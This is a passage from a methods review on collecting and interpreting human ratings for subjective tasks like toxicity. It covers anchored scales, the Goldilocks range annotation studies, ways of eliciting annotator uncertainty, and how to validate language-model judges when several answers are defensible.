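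The pairwise ranking method also ordered items more efficiently than separate scoring, so EASL's advantage in ordering doesn't depend on collecting amounts. The amounts did affect the spread of the scores. For example, the statement "democrats are corrupt", which had a reference score of 0 out of 100, scored 7.4 with EASL and 7.1 with separate scoring, but 29.9 with pairwise ranking. Stretching the ranking scores afterwards wouldn't solve this in general, because the scores for a collection of only liberal statements would also be stretched across the whole scale.

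A final experiment ranked ten machine translation systems, and EASL reproduced the official ranking with fewer scores than separate scoring needed. None of the experiments had annotators score random sets of five, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from seeing items together and how much from choosing which items to score.

Grouping similar items could also distort scores. An annotator who sees five almost equally toxic comments may exaggerate the differences between them, and EASL has no fixed examples to discourage this.

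### Scoring against a reference sentence

*RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) combines rating with comparison to judge sentences that software systems generate from structured data. It builds on magnitude estimation, in which annotators score sentences in proportion to a reference sentence with a fixed score. If the reference has 100, a sentence that seems twice as good gets 200. RankME annotators see the sentences from all the systems and score them relative to one another, whereas in ordinary magnitude estimation they compare one sentence with the reference.

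Three crowdworkers judged each of 100 sentences from three systems. The table gives the intraclass correlation when workers judged each quality in a separate task:

| Quality | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Seeing the sentences together explains only part of the improvement, since magnitude estimation alone raised agreement on naturalness and overall quality. Having workers judge each quality separately mattered even more. When they judged all three at once, RankME's agreement fell to 0.11 for naturalness and 0.10 for overall quality, and the six-point scale did better than RankME on informativeness (0.93 against 0.72).

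RankME was the only format that clearly ranked the three systems by overall quality, but it separated them less clearly on informativeness than ordinary magnitude estimation did. The three systems came from a competition whose organisers also used RankME to judge 20 entries and a baseline, as *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes. Workers saw five outputs at a time.

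Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, tested the method on chatbot replies, with 40 workers for each format and a human-written reply fixed at 100. For coherence, the method's intraclass correlation was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for a six-point scale and 0.80 for best-worst scaling. But workers' scores for readability and coherence correlated at 0.79, compared with 0.10 on the six-point scale. They suspect anchoring bias, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. The correlation was still 0.77 when software computed a number for each reference reply to replace the 100, so if a reference number is the cause, the problem isn't specific to 100.

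Each conversation also had its own reference reply, so a score of 120 in one conversation doesn't necessarily mean the same as 120 in another. This matters little for ranking chatbots that all answer the same prompts, but it would matter if a platform used the scale to set one cut-off for all comments.

### Shared examples in Goldilocks

Goldilocks, the method of Chen and colleagues, starts every annotator with the same scale and the same five to seven anchors, which are example items fixed at points on the scale to show what those points mean. The anchors are spread as widely as possible to help the annotator find roughly the right region. As the annotator moves the slider, the screen also shows the nearest scored items above and below the handle, next to the item being judged, so the annotator can place the new item between them.

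Comments that the annotator has already scored also appear on the scale, so the annotator can check new answers against old ones instead of relying on memory. In the full method, annotators give a lower and an upper bound, but in the two studies of anchors they gave a single position.

A new project has no scored examples, so Chen and colleagues designed a "cold start" procedure. Someone draws random items from the collection, then replaces some with new draws until the set covers the collection well and its members differ as much as possible. They place the items on the scale one by one and can move earlier items. Crowdworkers can do this, with the researchers combining their placements, or the project's designers can do it and so decide what the scale means.

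Workers judged the toxicity of 100 short Wikipedia comments, half of which an earlier dataset had labelled toxic. They also judged how filling the food in 80 photographs looked (which the researchers call "satiety") and the ages of the people in 100 portraits.

For toxicity, the researchers picked seven anchor comments by hand from a trial of the cold start procedure with crowdworkers. For food, they placed the seven anchor photographs on the scale themselves. For age, they randomly selected a portrait for each of seven age levels and placed it at the person's true age.

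In total, 655 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk took part in the paper's three main studies. Each had an approval rate of at least 90% and more than 1,000 approved tasks, and had to complete a practice item correctly before starting. Median pay was about $10 an hour.

### Study 1: examples instead of descriptions

Chen and colleagues first tested whether examples make different annotators agree more. Some workers saw a scale with text anchors, such as "Not Toxic at All" at 1, "Somewhat Toxic" at 4 and "Extremely Toxic" at 7. Others saw the seven example items instead. Ten workers in each condition scored each item, and the researchers converted positions on the scale to numbers from 0 to 1. They measured disagreement by the standard error of each item's mean score, averaged over all items:

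| Material | Standard error, text | Standard error, examples | Share of scale used, text | Share of scale used, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.073 | 0.064 | 77% | 79% |
| Satiety | 0.064 | 0.055 | 60% | 64% |
| Age | 0.028 | 0.044 | 70% | 59% |

Examples reduced disagreement by about 13% for both toxicity and satiety. On a seven-point toxicity scale, the typical spread between workers would fall from about 1.4 points to 1.2. Ten ratings with examples were therefore about as precise as 13 with text. Workers also used slightly more of the scale when they had examples, so the closer agreement didn't come from crowding their answers into a smaller part of it.

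All the differences were statistically significant, but the test treated every item as independent even though the same ten workers scored all the items in a batch. One unusual worker could therefore affect the scores of many items, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the significance levels suggest.

For age, the typical spread rose from about five years to more than eight. People already share a scale for age, and the text version marked it in ten-year steps. The example version replaced those numbers with portraits, so workers first had to guess how old the people in them were. Chen and colleagues suggest that workers were unsure about the older faces and so were reluctant to use the top of the scale, which would explain why they used less of the scale overall. However, disagreement rose most for younger people, which this explanation doesn't obviously predict.

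The researchers concluded that examples help mainly when people don't already agree on what the scale means. Their full method therefore shows text and examples together. That is a sensible precaution, but Study 1 tested examples as a replacement for text, so it doesn't show how much examples add to a scale that already has good descriptions.

### Study 2: earlier answers as extra examples

The next study tested whether seeing their own earlier answers makes annotators more consistent with themselves. Each worker scored a sequence of 20 items, in which the first item came up again in tenth and twentieth place. All workers saw three fixed examples, and half also saw the items they had already scored. The software hid their earlier placement of the repeated item, so they couldn't just copy it. The table shows how far workers moved the item each time, as a share of the scale:

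| Material | Earlier answers shown? | First to second placement | Second to third placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | No | 0.105 | 0.062 |
| Toxicity | Yes | 0.133 | 0.090 |
| Satiety | No | 0.140 | 0.086 |
| Satiety | Yes | 0.126 | 0.052 |
| Age | No | 0.110 | 0.063 |
| Age | Yes | 0.063 | 0.066 |

Showing earlier answers did not significantly affect how much workers improved. For toxicity, they became more consistent over time in both conditions, probably because they were getting used to the scale.

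Chen and colleagues then looked only at the 30% of sessions in which workers had moved the item most between the first two placements. With earlier answers shown, the median movement fell by 81% for toxicity and 92% for satiety, compared with 69% and 74% without them. But these groups contained only 12 to 15 sessions each, and the differences were not significant.

Selecting extreme sessions also makes some improvement likely by chance, because an unusually large movement tends to be followed by a smaller one. For toxicity, workers who saw their earlier answers started with larger movements (0.347 against 0.244), so chance alone could produce a bigger fall. Chance doesn't explain the satiety result in this way, because the starting movements were similar.

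Even if annotators became clearly more self-consistent, their scores wouldn't necessarily be more accurate. If someone scores an early comment wrongly and then uses it as a reference, their later scores will be consistent with the mistake.

### When everyone agrees with a bad anchor

Shared anchors could have the same effect on a whole group. Suppose the project's designers misread a friendly remark in an unfamiliar dialect and make it the anchor for 6 out of 7 on a toxicity scale. Annotators unsure about similar remarks might all place them near 6. The standard error would fall, so the data would appear better.

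Study 1 can't rule this out because it measured agreement, not accuracy. Toxicity has no true values to check against. The portraits had true ages, but the researchers used them only to place the examples.

Agreement between statistical methods can be misleading for the same reason. Zhao and colleagues combined the painting experts' ratings and comparisons after collecting both. They used the paintings on which the ratings agreed closely as anchors for the five-point scale, and used the comparisons to order the rest. Two methods of computing the scores differed by an average of 0.157 points with anchors and 0.282 without them. But both methods used the same anchors, so they would also have agreed if the anchors had been wrong.

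Listening tests provide more direct evidence that the choice of anchor can change scores. In MUSHRA, a common format, listeners rate several versions of a recording together, including a high-quality reference and usually one or more deliberately degraded anchors. Listeners also score the anchors, which they don't do in Goldilocks.

*Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024) found that a high-quality anchor lowered listeners' scores for other speech-generating systems. A very poor anchor, which scored 20 out of 100 in Tamil, seemed to have no effect on the others. The paper recommends considering tests without anchors. Listeners may also misjudge the anchors. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), one group rated a medium-quality anchor almost as low as the worst one, and a change in the training strongly affected how a later group rated anchors.

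Fixed anchors don't fully stabilize the scale either. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which the anchors stayed the same, but scores still shifted depending on whether the other recordings included more good ones or more bad ones. Goldilocks could have a similar problem, particularly because the annotator's own earlier items join the scale. A comment might get a different score in a batch of vile comments than in a batch of friendly ones, even with the same seven examples.

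Chen and colleagues recommend anchors that cover the whole scale and that people find easy to place. They warn that anchors drawn at random from a large collection can miss rare extremes. If the worst anchor is only moderately toxic but sits at the top of the scale, annotators have nowhere to put a much worse comment. They also suggest using newly scored items as anchors in later rounds and re-scoring the original ones, but didn't test this. Repeated rounds could correct a bad anchor, but they could also preserve the error if it has already influenced the new scores.

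### Later work with scored examples

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, used the Goldilocks interface to rate toxicity and the similarity of word pairs. For anchors, they chose five evenly spaced examples on which earlier annotators had disagreed least, and they also showed text labels. Choosing anchors by low disagreement avoids examples that people find confusing, but it can't rule out errors that the earlier annotators shared. Every condition used anchors, so the study doesn't show what the anchors contributed.

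*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) provides a more informative test, comparing written rules with past decisions. Sixty crowdworkers rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, and 35 members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments. Some participants saw written guidelines. Others saw up to 15 similar past cases and their decisions, chose which ones applied as precedents, and then gave their own verdict. The researchers also computed a verdict from the precedents each person chose. They counted a verdict as accurate if it matched existing judgments from the same community or demographic group.

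In four of the five groups, including both that rated toxicity, the computed verdicts were 16 to 23 percentage points more accurate than verdicts based on rules. But people who decided for themselves after seeing the same cases did not do significantly better than people with rules in any of those four groups. In the fifth group, only the people who decided for themselves did significantly better than people with rules.

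These results cast doubt on whether people will apply scored examples just because they are shown them. They don't contradict Study 1, because the past cases were not arranged along a scale and the outcome was accuracy, not agreement. The groups were also small, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Accuracy here meant matching existing judgments, so computing verdicts from past cases would also reproduce any bias in those judgments.

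Researchers could check for harmful anchors by having two groups of annotators score the same comments, each using a different set of anchor examples, ideally placed on the scale by people from different backgrounds. If annotators agree well within each group but the groups' average scores differ, the anchors are probably influencing the results. Including some comments already judged by people who know the relevant dialects or communities would help show which set is closer to the intended meaning of "toxic".

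## What does a single score hide, and how can annotators express doubt?

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo all use a toxicity scale from 1 to 7 in the same way. They rate three comments, and each comment gets an average score of 4:

| Comment | Ana | Ben | Cleo | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nice work, genius" | 4 | 4 | 4 | None of them can tell whether it is a friendly joke or an insult |
| A harsh joke about a politician | 6 | 5 | 1 | Ana and Ben find it contemptuous, while Cleo is sure it is fair satire |
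| A threat | 6 | 5 | 1 | Cleo meant 7 but read the scale backwards |

The ratings for "Nice work, genius" all match, so it would score as the clearest of the three comments on an agreement measure, although nobody knows what it means. The joke and the threat have identical ratings, so no calculation from these numbers can show that Cleo holds a different opinion about one and made a mistake about the other. On a platform that hides comments with an average of 5 or more, the mistake would keep the threat online.

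Ambiguity is one annotator's uncertainty about where an item belongs. Disagreement is a difference between annotators about where it belongs. An error is a rating that the annotator would take back after another careful look. Each needs a different solution. Seeing the rest of the conversation would probably resolve the ambiguity of "Nice work, genius". More context may not settle the disagreement over whether the joke is fair, so the project has to decide whose view counts or keep both. Cleo's rating is an error, so it only needs correcting.

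Researchers often use two technical terms instead. "Aleatoric" uncertainty is inherent in the thing itself, as in the roll of a die, while "epistemic" uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. But they apply these terms to disagreement in opposite ways. Chen and colleagues call disagreement epistemic in their work on Goldilocks, whereas *Subjective Logic Encodings* (Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou, 2025) treats it as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty. Both uses are defensible, since further discussion may never lead Cleo and Ana to agree, but a researcher who wants to know the average opinion can learn more by asking more people. The plain terms avoid this confusion.

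Projects can record doubt in several ways:

| Method | What the annotator does | What it can record | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated ratings | Rates the same item again | How stable one person's answers are | Graded scales, categories and comparisons |
| Stated confidence | Says how sure they are | The amount of doubt, but not which other answers seem plausible | Categories |
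| Soft labels | Divides 100% among the labels | How likely each label seems | Mostly categories |
| Response sets | Selects every reasonable label | Which labels remain possible | Categories and short ordinal scales |

None of the studies of confidence, soft labels or response sets described here asked people how unsure they were about a rating on a continuous scale. Range annotation is designed to record this uncertainty by having the annotator mark a lower and an upper bound.

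### Asking again

Repeating a rating helps to separate disagreement from error. Let *m* be a comment's average score across people, *d*ᵢ the distance between annotator *i*'s settled opinion and that average, and *e* the error in a single rating. Each rating is then *m* + *d*ᵢ + *e*, and if the errors are independent of people's opinions, the variance of the ratings is

Var(*d*) + Var(*e*)

Half the average squared difference between each person's two ratings estimates Var(*e*). The ratings 6, 5 and 1 have a variance of 7. If the annotators give the threat 6, 5 and 7 the second time, the squared differences are 0, 0 and 36, and the estimate is 6, so error accounts for most of the spread. If they repeat their scores for the joke exactly, the estimate is 0, and the spread is probably real disagreement.

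This method can miss ambiguity. All three annotators might give "Nice work, genius" a 4 both times, because 4 is a natural choice for someone who can't decide. If their ratings change, the cause could be doubt or carelessness. Repeating every item also doubles the cost, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small share. The same check works for language models. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured how inconsistent model judges are with themselves across several text generation tasks.

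Asking more people shows disagreement more accurately, but estimating the spread well takes many ratings. For ratings that roughly follow a bell curve, the standard error of the variance is about 71% of the variance with five annotators and about 14% with 100.

### Stated confidence

A project can also ask annotators how sure they are after each label. This adds only one question and records ambiguity directly, if people can judge their own doubt. But annotators may mean different things by "80% sure", just as they use rating scales differently. A confidence rating also doesn't show which other scores the annotator considered. Someone who gives a comment a 4 with 50% confidence may be hesitating between 3 and 5, or between 1 and 7.

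Vasilakes and colleagues developed a way to combine confidence with disagreement and with estimates of each annotator's reliability. Each label becomes an "opinion", made up of a belief *b* in each possible label and an uncertainty *u*, which together add up to 1. If Ana calls a comment toxic with an uncertainty of 0.2, her belief in "toxic" is 0.8. If Ben calls it not toxic with an uncertainty of 0.6, his belief in "not toxic" is 0.4. The method combines two opinions like this:

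*b* = (*b*₁*u*₂ + *b*₂*u*₁) / (*u*₁ + *u*₂ − *u*₁*u*₂)

*u* = *u*₁*u*₂ / (*u*₁ + *u*₂ − *u*₁*u*₂)

The result is a belief of about 0.71 in "toxic" and 0.12 in "not toxic", with an uncertainty of 0.18. Splitting the uncertainty evenly between the two labels gives "toxic" a probability of 79%, whereas a plain vote would give it 50%.

An annotator's beliefs are scaled down by their reliability before the opinions are combined. If Ana's reliability is 0.5, her belief falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and her uncertainty rises to 0.6. Her opinion then counts as much as Ben's, and the probability returns to 50%. A model trained on these opinions learns how likely each label is and how certain that estimate is.

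The formula treats each opinion as separate evidence, which is questionable when everyone is unsure for the same reason. Suppose ten annotators each call "Nice work, genius" toxic with an uncertainty of 0.6. The formula gives a combined uncertainty of only 0.13 and a 93% probability of "toxic". But if the annotators all lack the same context, asking ten of them tells us little more about what the comment means than asking one.

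In simulations with ten annotators and five labels, the method recovered the true label distributions better than majority votes or simple averages. Vasilakes and colleagues simulated annotators because they knew of no real dataset that records confidence, reliability and disagreement together. They report that the method matched existing methods on real data, so its practical advantage is still unproven.

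*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested stated confidence with language models as annotators. Three small models judged whether students had shown that they understood a maths problem, then gave the probability that their verdict was correct. Three human experts had made the same 2,100 yes-or-no decisions and split two to one on 213 of them.

| Model | Mean confidence, experts unanimous | Mean confidence, experts split | Chance that a correct verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one |
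|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.9% | 83.3% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.4% | 76.9% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 98.0% | 68% |

All three models were less confident where the experts disagreed, but Gemini gave only three different confidence values and was nearly always close to certain. Confidence was still useful when it varied enough. Passing Claude Haiku's less confident verdicts to a larger model produced almost as much agreement with the experts as using the larger model for everything (a kappa of 0.802 against 0.819) and cost 76% less. These results don't show how well people can report their own confidence.

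The experts also took nearly one standard deviation longer on the decisions they disagreed about. Response time takes almost no effort to record, so it could be a practical sign of doubt. It isn't always useful, though. Kaufmann and colleagues found that it didn't help in training reward models.

### Dividing probability among labels

A soft label gives a probability for every possible label. Researchers can calculate one from many people's votes or ask each annotator to divide 100% among the labels. Chung, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers*, tried this and several simpler formats for labeling the emotions in photographs of faces. The most detailed formats took longer but did not predict the crowd's answers most accurately. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*,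 used soft labels from individuals to train image classifiers. They needed far fewer annotators for similar performance, but each annotation took much longer.

Soft labels from individuals can separate ambiguity from disagreement. If the labels are numbers, the total variance has two parts:

total variance = average variance within each person's answer + variance of people's averages

Suppose Ana and Ben each divide their probability evenly between 3 and 5. Each answer has a variance of 1, and both averages are 4, so all the variance comes from ambiguity. If Ana instead puts 100% on 3 and Ben puts 100% on 5, neither answer has any variance, but their averages differ, so all the variance comes from disagreement. Researchers have to keep each person's answer to tell these cases apart, because pooling the answers gives 50% on 3 and 50% on 5 in both. The formula treats the steps of the scale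 as equally wide, and it would count a mistake like Cleo's as disagreement.

Soft labels change what a classifier learns. Training on the label "toxic" alone pushes the predicted probability *p* towards 100%. If the soft label is 70% toxic, the usual loss is

−0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*)

This is smallest when *p* is 0.7, so the classifier learns to give less extreme probabilities for doubtful comments. It doesn't learn whether the 30% came from hesitant annotators or from a minority who were sure.

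### Selecting every reasonable answer

Most rating tasks use forced choice, where the annotator has to pick one option even if several seem right. With a response set, the annotator instead selects every option they consider reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study "rating indeterminacy", where a task's criteria allow more than one valid interpretation, so several ratings can be correct.

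Forced choice can make very different opinions look the same. Suppose ten people judge two comments:

| Comment | Response sets | Forced choices | People who accept "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | All ten accept both labels | 5 toxic, 5 not toxic | 100% |
| Divisive | Five accept only "toxic" and five only "not toxic" | 5 toxic, 5 not toxic | 50% |

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, gives a general model of this problem. For a yes-or-no question, it comes down to

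P(someone chooses "toxic") = *θ*ₜ + *f* × *θ*ᵦ

Here *θ*ₜ is the share of people who accept only "toxic", *θ*ᵦ is the share who accept both labels, and *f* is the probability that someone who accepts both will choose "toxic". If half the people choose "toxic", infinitely many combinations of these three numbers fit the data. The researchers prove that forced choices determine the response sets only if the task has a separate option for every possible set. This example would need a "maybe" option, with instructions to use it whenever both labels are reasonable.

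Civil Comments annotators had a "hard to say" option, but it could mean either that both labels were reasonable or that the annotator didn't understand the comment. It also counts the same as "not toxic" in a comment's score.

### How forced choice can favour the wrong judge

The loss of information matters when developers check a model judge against people. Suppose people find 60 of 100 comments clearly not toxic and 20 clearly toxic, and think either label is reasonable for the remaining 20. When they have to choose, they label those remaining comments "not toxic". Judge A also rates both labels as reasonable for these comments, but outputs "toxic" when it must give only one. Judge B rates only "not toxic" as reasonable for them.

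| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches people's forced choices | 80% | 100% |
| Matches people's response sets | 100% | 80% |
| Comments for which the judge accepts "toxic" (40 for people) | 40 | 20 |

A developer who looks only at forced choices would select Judge B. If the goal is to hide every comment that people could reasonably call toxic, Judge B would miss half of them.

Guerdan and colleagues use a number, *β*, to describe how people resolve doubt. It is the probability that someone who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, which here is "toxic". If 40% of people choose "toxic" and *β* is 0.3, the share who accept it is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 58%. With a cut-off of 50%, the platform would keep the comment based on the forced choices (40%) but hide it based on the response sets (58%).

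Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, which covered qualities such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They selected judges by different measures of agreement with people, then checked how well the selected judges filtered out unwanted text and estimated how common a quality was. They report that judges selected by standard methods based on forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

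An earlier round with eight models shows where such gaps come from. The models resolved doubt very differently, with *β* ranging from about 0.1 to 0.53 when they judged the fluency of summaries. One measure based on forced choices ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo as the best judge of fluency, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points of bias. In another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, a standard measure did select the best judge.

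Guerdan and colleagues partly simulated the human data in this experiment. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers generated human response sets by assuming different values of *β*, within the range they had estimated for the models. They also used the same value for every item in a task, although people are probably more willing to accept a second answer for some items than others.

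Their measure of success also favours response sets. In the filtering job, for example, the correct decision depended on how many people would accept a label, not on how many would choose it, so selecting judges by response sets should work well almost by definition. That test is right for a platform that wants to catch everything people could reasonably call toxic, but one that wants to act only when most people would choose "toxic" has less reason to switch.

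Response sets may require more thought, but a project doesn't have to collect them for every item. In the experiment, 100 pairs of ratings, each with a forced choice and a response set, were enough to estimate how the two formats were related. Selecting judges with this estimate worked almost as well as having response sets for all the items. Adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option is even simpler.

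If a project has collected only forced-choice answers, the researchers recommend comparing the full distributions of human and model answers rather than just the most common answers. One such measure did nearly as well as response sets when *β* was below about 0.2 to 0.3. All these methods require separate answer options, so they don't directly apply to a judge that gives scores from 1 to 100.

### Doctors who could choose two levels

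*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) asked twenty emergency physicians to read descriptions of symptoms and judge how urgently each person needed care. They used an ordinal scale with four levels: staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately. Five physicians rated each case, and they could choose two neighbouring levels if both were defensible, which is a simple kind of response set.

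This format can show that annotators agree that a case is uncertain. In 170 of the benchmark's 697 consensus cases, the consensus is that two levels are defensible. Some of these labels came from existing datasets rather than from the new panel. Forcing physicians to choose one level could have made them appear divided on such a case even if they agreed completely.

In 217 other cases, the physicians' answers differed too much for a consensus. Linzmayer and colleagues call these cases "ambiguous", although in this report's terms the format mainly shows disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.04 for these cases and 0.86 for the 450 on which the panel agreed. The researchers sorted the cases by how much the physicians agreed, so a large gap was inevitable.

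For each of the 217 cases, the benchmark keeps the distribution of the physicians' judgments rather than a single answer, and compares it with the answers of 12 language models. No model closely matched the physicians, and the models' answers were generally more concentrated. The comparison isn't entirely equal, because the models had to choose a single level. Each model also answered only five times per case, and repeated answers from one model aren't a good substitute for the opinions of different people.

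### Checking a model's probabilities against scalar labels

Researchers can also use labels that record doubt to check whether a model's probabilities are accurate. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the comments it rates as 70% likely to be toxic are toxic. The usual test groups predictions into bins, such as 60% to 80%, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of comments in that bin that are toxic.

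The number of bins can change which model has the worst calibration. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme tested four models on indirect answers, such as "I might have to", to yes-or-no questions in *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations*. A model with 1.3 billion parameters had the worst calibration with five bins, but a smaller model, BERT-large, had the worst with 100.

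Comparing the model with people on each item avoids bins. One dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 votes per item on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Collecting so many votes is expensive. Jiang and colleagues propose using two or three slider ratings of how likely the sentence is to be true. They convert the model's three probabilities into a single score:

score = 1 × *p*(follows) + 0.2 × *p*(neither) + 0 × *p*(contradicts)

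If a model gives probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, its score is 0.66. If people's average slider rating is 0.75, the error is 0.09. The researchers compared this kind of error with the error against the 100 votes, both as percentages:

| Model | Error against 100 votes | Error against slider ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained classifier | 28.7 | 47.9 |
| BERT, trained to reduce bias | 23.7 | 27.7 |
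| RoBERTa-base | 18.3 | 24.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 16.1 | 23.6 |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on adversarial examples | 14.4 | 23.1 |

The two measures rank the models in the same order. But the last three models differ by only 1.1 points on the slider measure, compared with 3.9 on the other, so a few slider ratings may not reliably separate models of similar quality.

A model can also get the right score with the wrong probabilities. If it gives "neither" 100%, its score is 0.2, the same as if it gives "follows" 20% and "contradicts" 80%. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat the slider error as a lower bound on the calibration error, and they prove that it is one under some assumptions. A large slider error is evidence that the probabilities are wrong, but they can also be wrong when the error is small.

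Averaging the slider ratings also hides the difference between ambiguity and disagreement. An average of 0.5 could come from two annotators who both think the odds are even, or from one who is certain the sentence is true and another who is certain it is false.

Adding slider ratings to the training data helped slightly. For RoBERTa-large, the error against the 100 votes fell from 16.1 to 15.0, and accuracy rose from 92.7% to 92.9%. In a separate test on claims from Wikipedia, slider ratings needed no more annotators per item than the original three-level labels. The researchers had first selected workers whose ratings correlated at more than 0.6 with the other workers' ratings, so an unscreened crowd might need more annotators per item.

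### Predicting where people will disagree

If a model could predict disagreement from the text alone, projects could send contested comments to more annotators and save money on the rest. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, tried this on three datasets of harmful language. Their models predicted the variance of each item's ratings, either directly or by first predicting the full distribution of ratings. The table gives the range of rank correlations between predicted and observed variance:

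| Dataset | Scale | Typical ratings per item | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 3 points | 4 | 0.34 to 0.39 |
| Hate speech | 3 points | 11 | 0.42 to 0.45 |
| Toxicity | 5 points | 5 | 0.29 to 0.31 |

These correlations probably understate how predictable disagreement is, because the variance observed across only four or five ratings per item is unreliable. The dataset with the most ratings per item had the highest correlations, which fits this explanation, although the tasks also differed.

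The models also predicted whether annotators would disagree at all. On the toxicity data, they scored about 0.92 on F1, a measure that combines the share of predicted cases that are correct with the share of real cases the model finds. Always predicting disagreement would also score 0.92, because annotators disagreed on about 85% of the items.

Variance measures how far apart ratings are, but it doesn't directly show whether people form two opposing camps. To measure that, Zhang and Çöltekin propose an "opposition index":

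index = 2 × min(*P*low, *P*high) × (1 − *P*mid)

*P*low, *P*mid and *P*high are the shares of ratings at the low end, in the middle and at the high end of the scale. The index is 1 if half the annotators choose each end, and 0 if either end gets no ratings. One comment in the offensive language dataset condemns the insults for women that it quotes. Three annotators called it not offensive and two called it offensive, so the index is 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8.

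The models could tell items with no opposition from those with some, but they badly underestimated the most divided ones, predicting around 0.4 for items with a true index near 1. Zhang and Çöltekin point out that such items were rare in the training data, and that a few careless ratings can make an item look more divided than it is. Some opposition also depends on annotators' beliefs and backgrounds, which a model can't infer from the text. Predictions like these could help a project decide which comments need more ratings, but they can't replace those ratings because they are least accurate where people disagree most.

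## Do ranges on a shared scale capture relative uncertainty?

A range records an annotator's doubt, but annotators can mean different things by its ends. If Ana marks "Nice work, genius" from 2 to 5 on a seven-point toxicity scale, the 2 could be the mildest score she considers possible or the mildest she considers likely. Goldilocks places example items along the scale and defines both ends of the range by them. The annotator marks the region where they can't distinguish the new item from the nearby examples. The paper by Chen and colleagues uses "relative uncertainty" in its title for this doubt about how an item ranks against other items, as opposed to doubt about how far its score is from a true value.

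### Working in from both ends

The annotator sets the two ends of the range separately:

1. The lower handle starts at the bottom of the scale. The annotator moves it up past every reference item that is clearly lower than the new item, and stops at the first one that is higher or that they can't tell apart from it.
2. The upper handle starts at the top. The annotator moves it down past every reference item that is clearly higher, and stops at the first one that is lower or that they can't tell apart. If the two handles meet, the annotator is completely certain.

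The finished range then joins the scale as a reference for that annotator's later items. The software shows reference ranges at their upper bounds in the first step and at their lower bounds in the second. If a reference comment has a range from 2 to 3.5, an annotator who finds the new comment clearly worse has to move the lower handle past 3.5, so the two ranges don't overlap.

Annotators only make comparisons at each step, which should be easier than dividing 100% among possible scores. But the precision of the range depends on the references. If no reference lies between 2 and 5, comparisons can't show where in that gap the range should end. An ambiguous reference also makes the ranges around it wider. The first references have single positions because pilot studies showed that people couldn't set meaningful ranges on a scale with nothing to compare against.

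### Reading comparisons off the ranges

Suppose Ana and Cleo mark ranges for three comments, and Cleo now reads the scale the right way round:

| Comment | Ana | Cleo |
|---|---|---|
| "Nice work, genius" | 2.0 to 5.0 | 2.5 to 5.5 |
| The joke about a politician | 5.5 to 6.5 | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| The threat | 6.0 to 7.0 | 6.5 to 7.0 |

One comment counts as higher than another if its whole range lies above the other's. If the ranges overlap, the two comments count as indistinguishable. The ranges then give three comparisons for each annotator:

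| Comparison | Ana | Cleo | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke against "Nice work, genius" | Higher | Lower | 50% higher, 50% lower |
| Threat against joke | Indistinguishable | Higher | 50% indistinguishable, 50% higher |
| Threat against "Nice work, genius" | Higher | Higher | 100% higher |

With single scores, "Nice work, genius" looked like the clearest comment because everyone gave it a 4. Here its wide, overlapping ranges show that both annotators are unsure. The joke's ranges are narrow and far apart, so Ana and Cleo are each fairly sure but disagree. Ranges still don't reveal mistakes. If Cleo had read the scale backwards again, she would have given the threat a narrow range at the wrong end, which would look like confident disagreement.

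### Study 3

Chen and colleagues tested whether ranges reproduce people's direct comparisons. They divided the comments and food photographs from Study 1 into groups of ten, and five workers marked ranges for each group. Other workers compared all 45 pairs in a group, judging whether the first item was higher than, lower than or indistinguishable from the second. Chen and colleagues used the share of workers who gave each answer as the reference distribution for that pair.

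The researchers also derived comparisons from single scores on a scale with text labels, in two ways. The first, called "direct", ranks two items by the scores a worker gave them. The second computes a 95% confidence interval for each item's average score and treats two items as indistinguishable if their intervals overlap.

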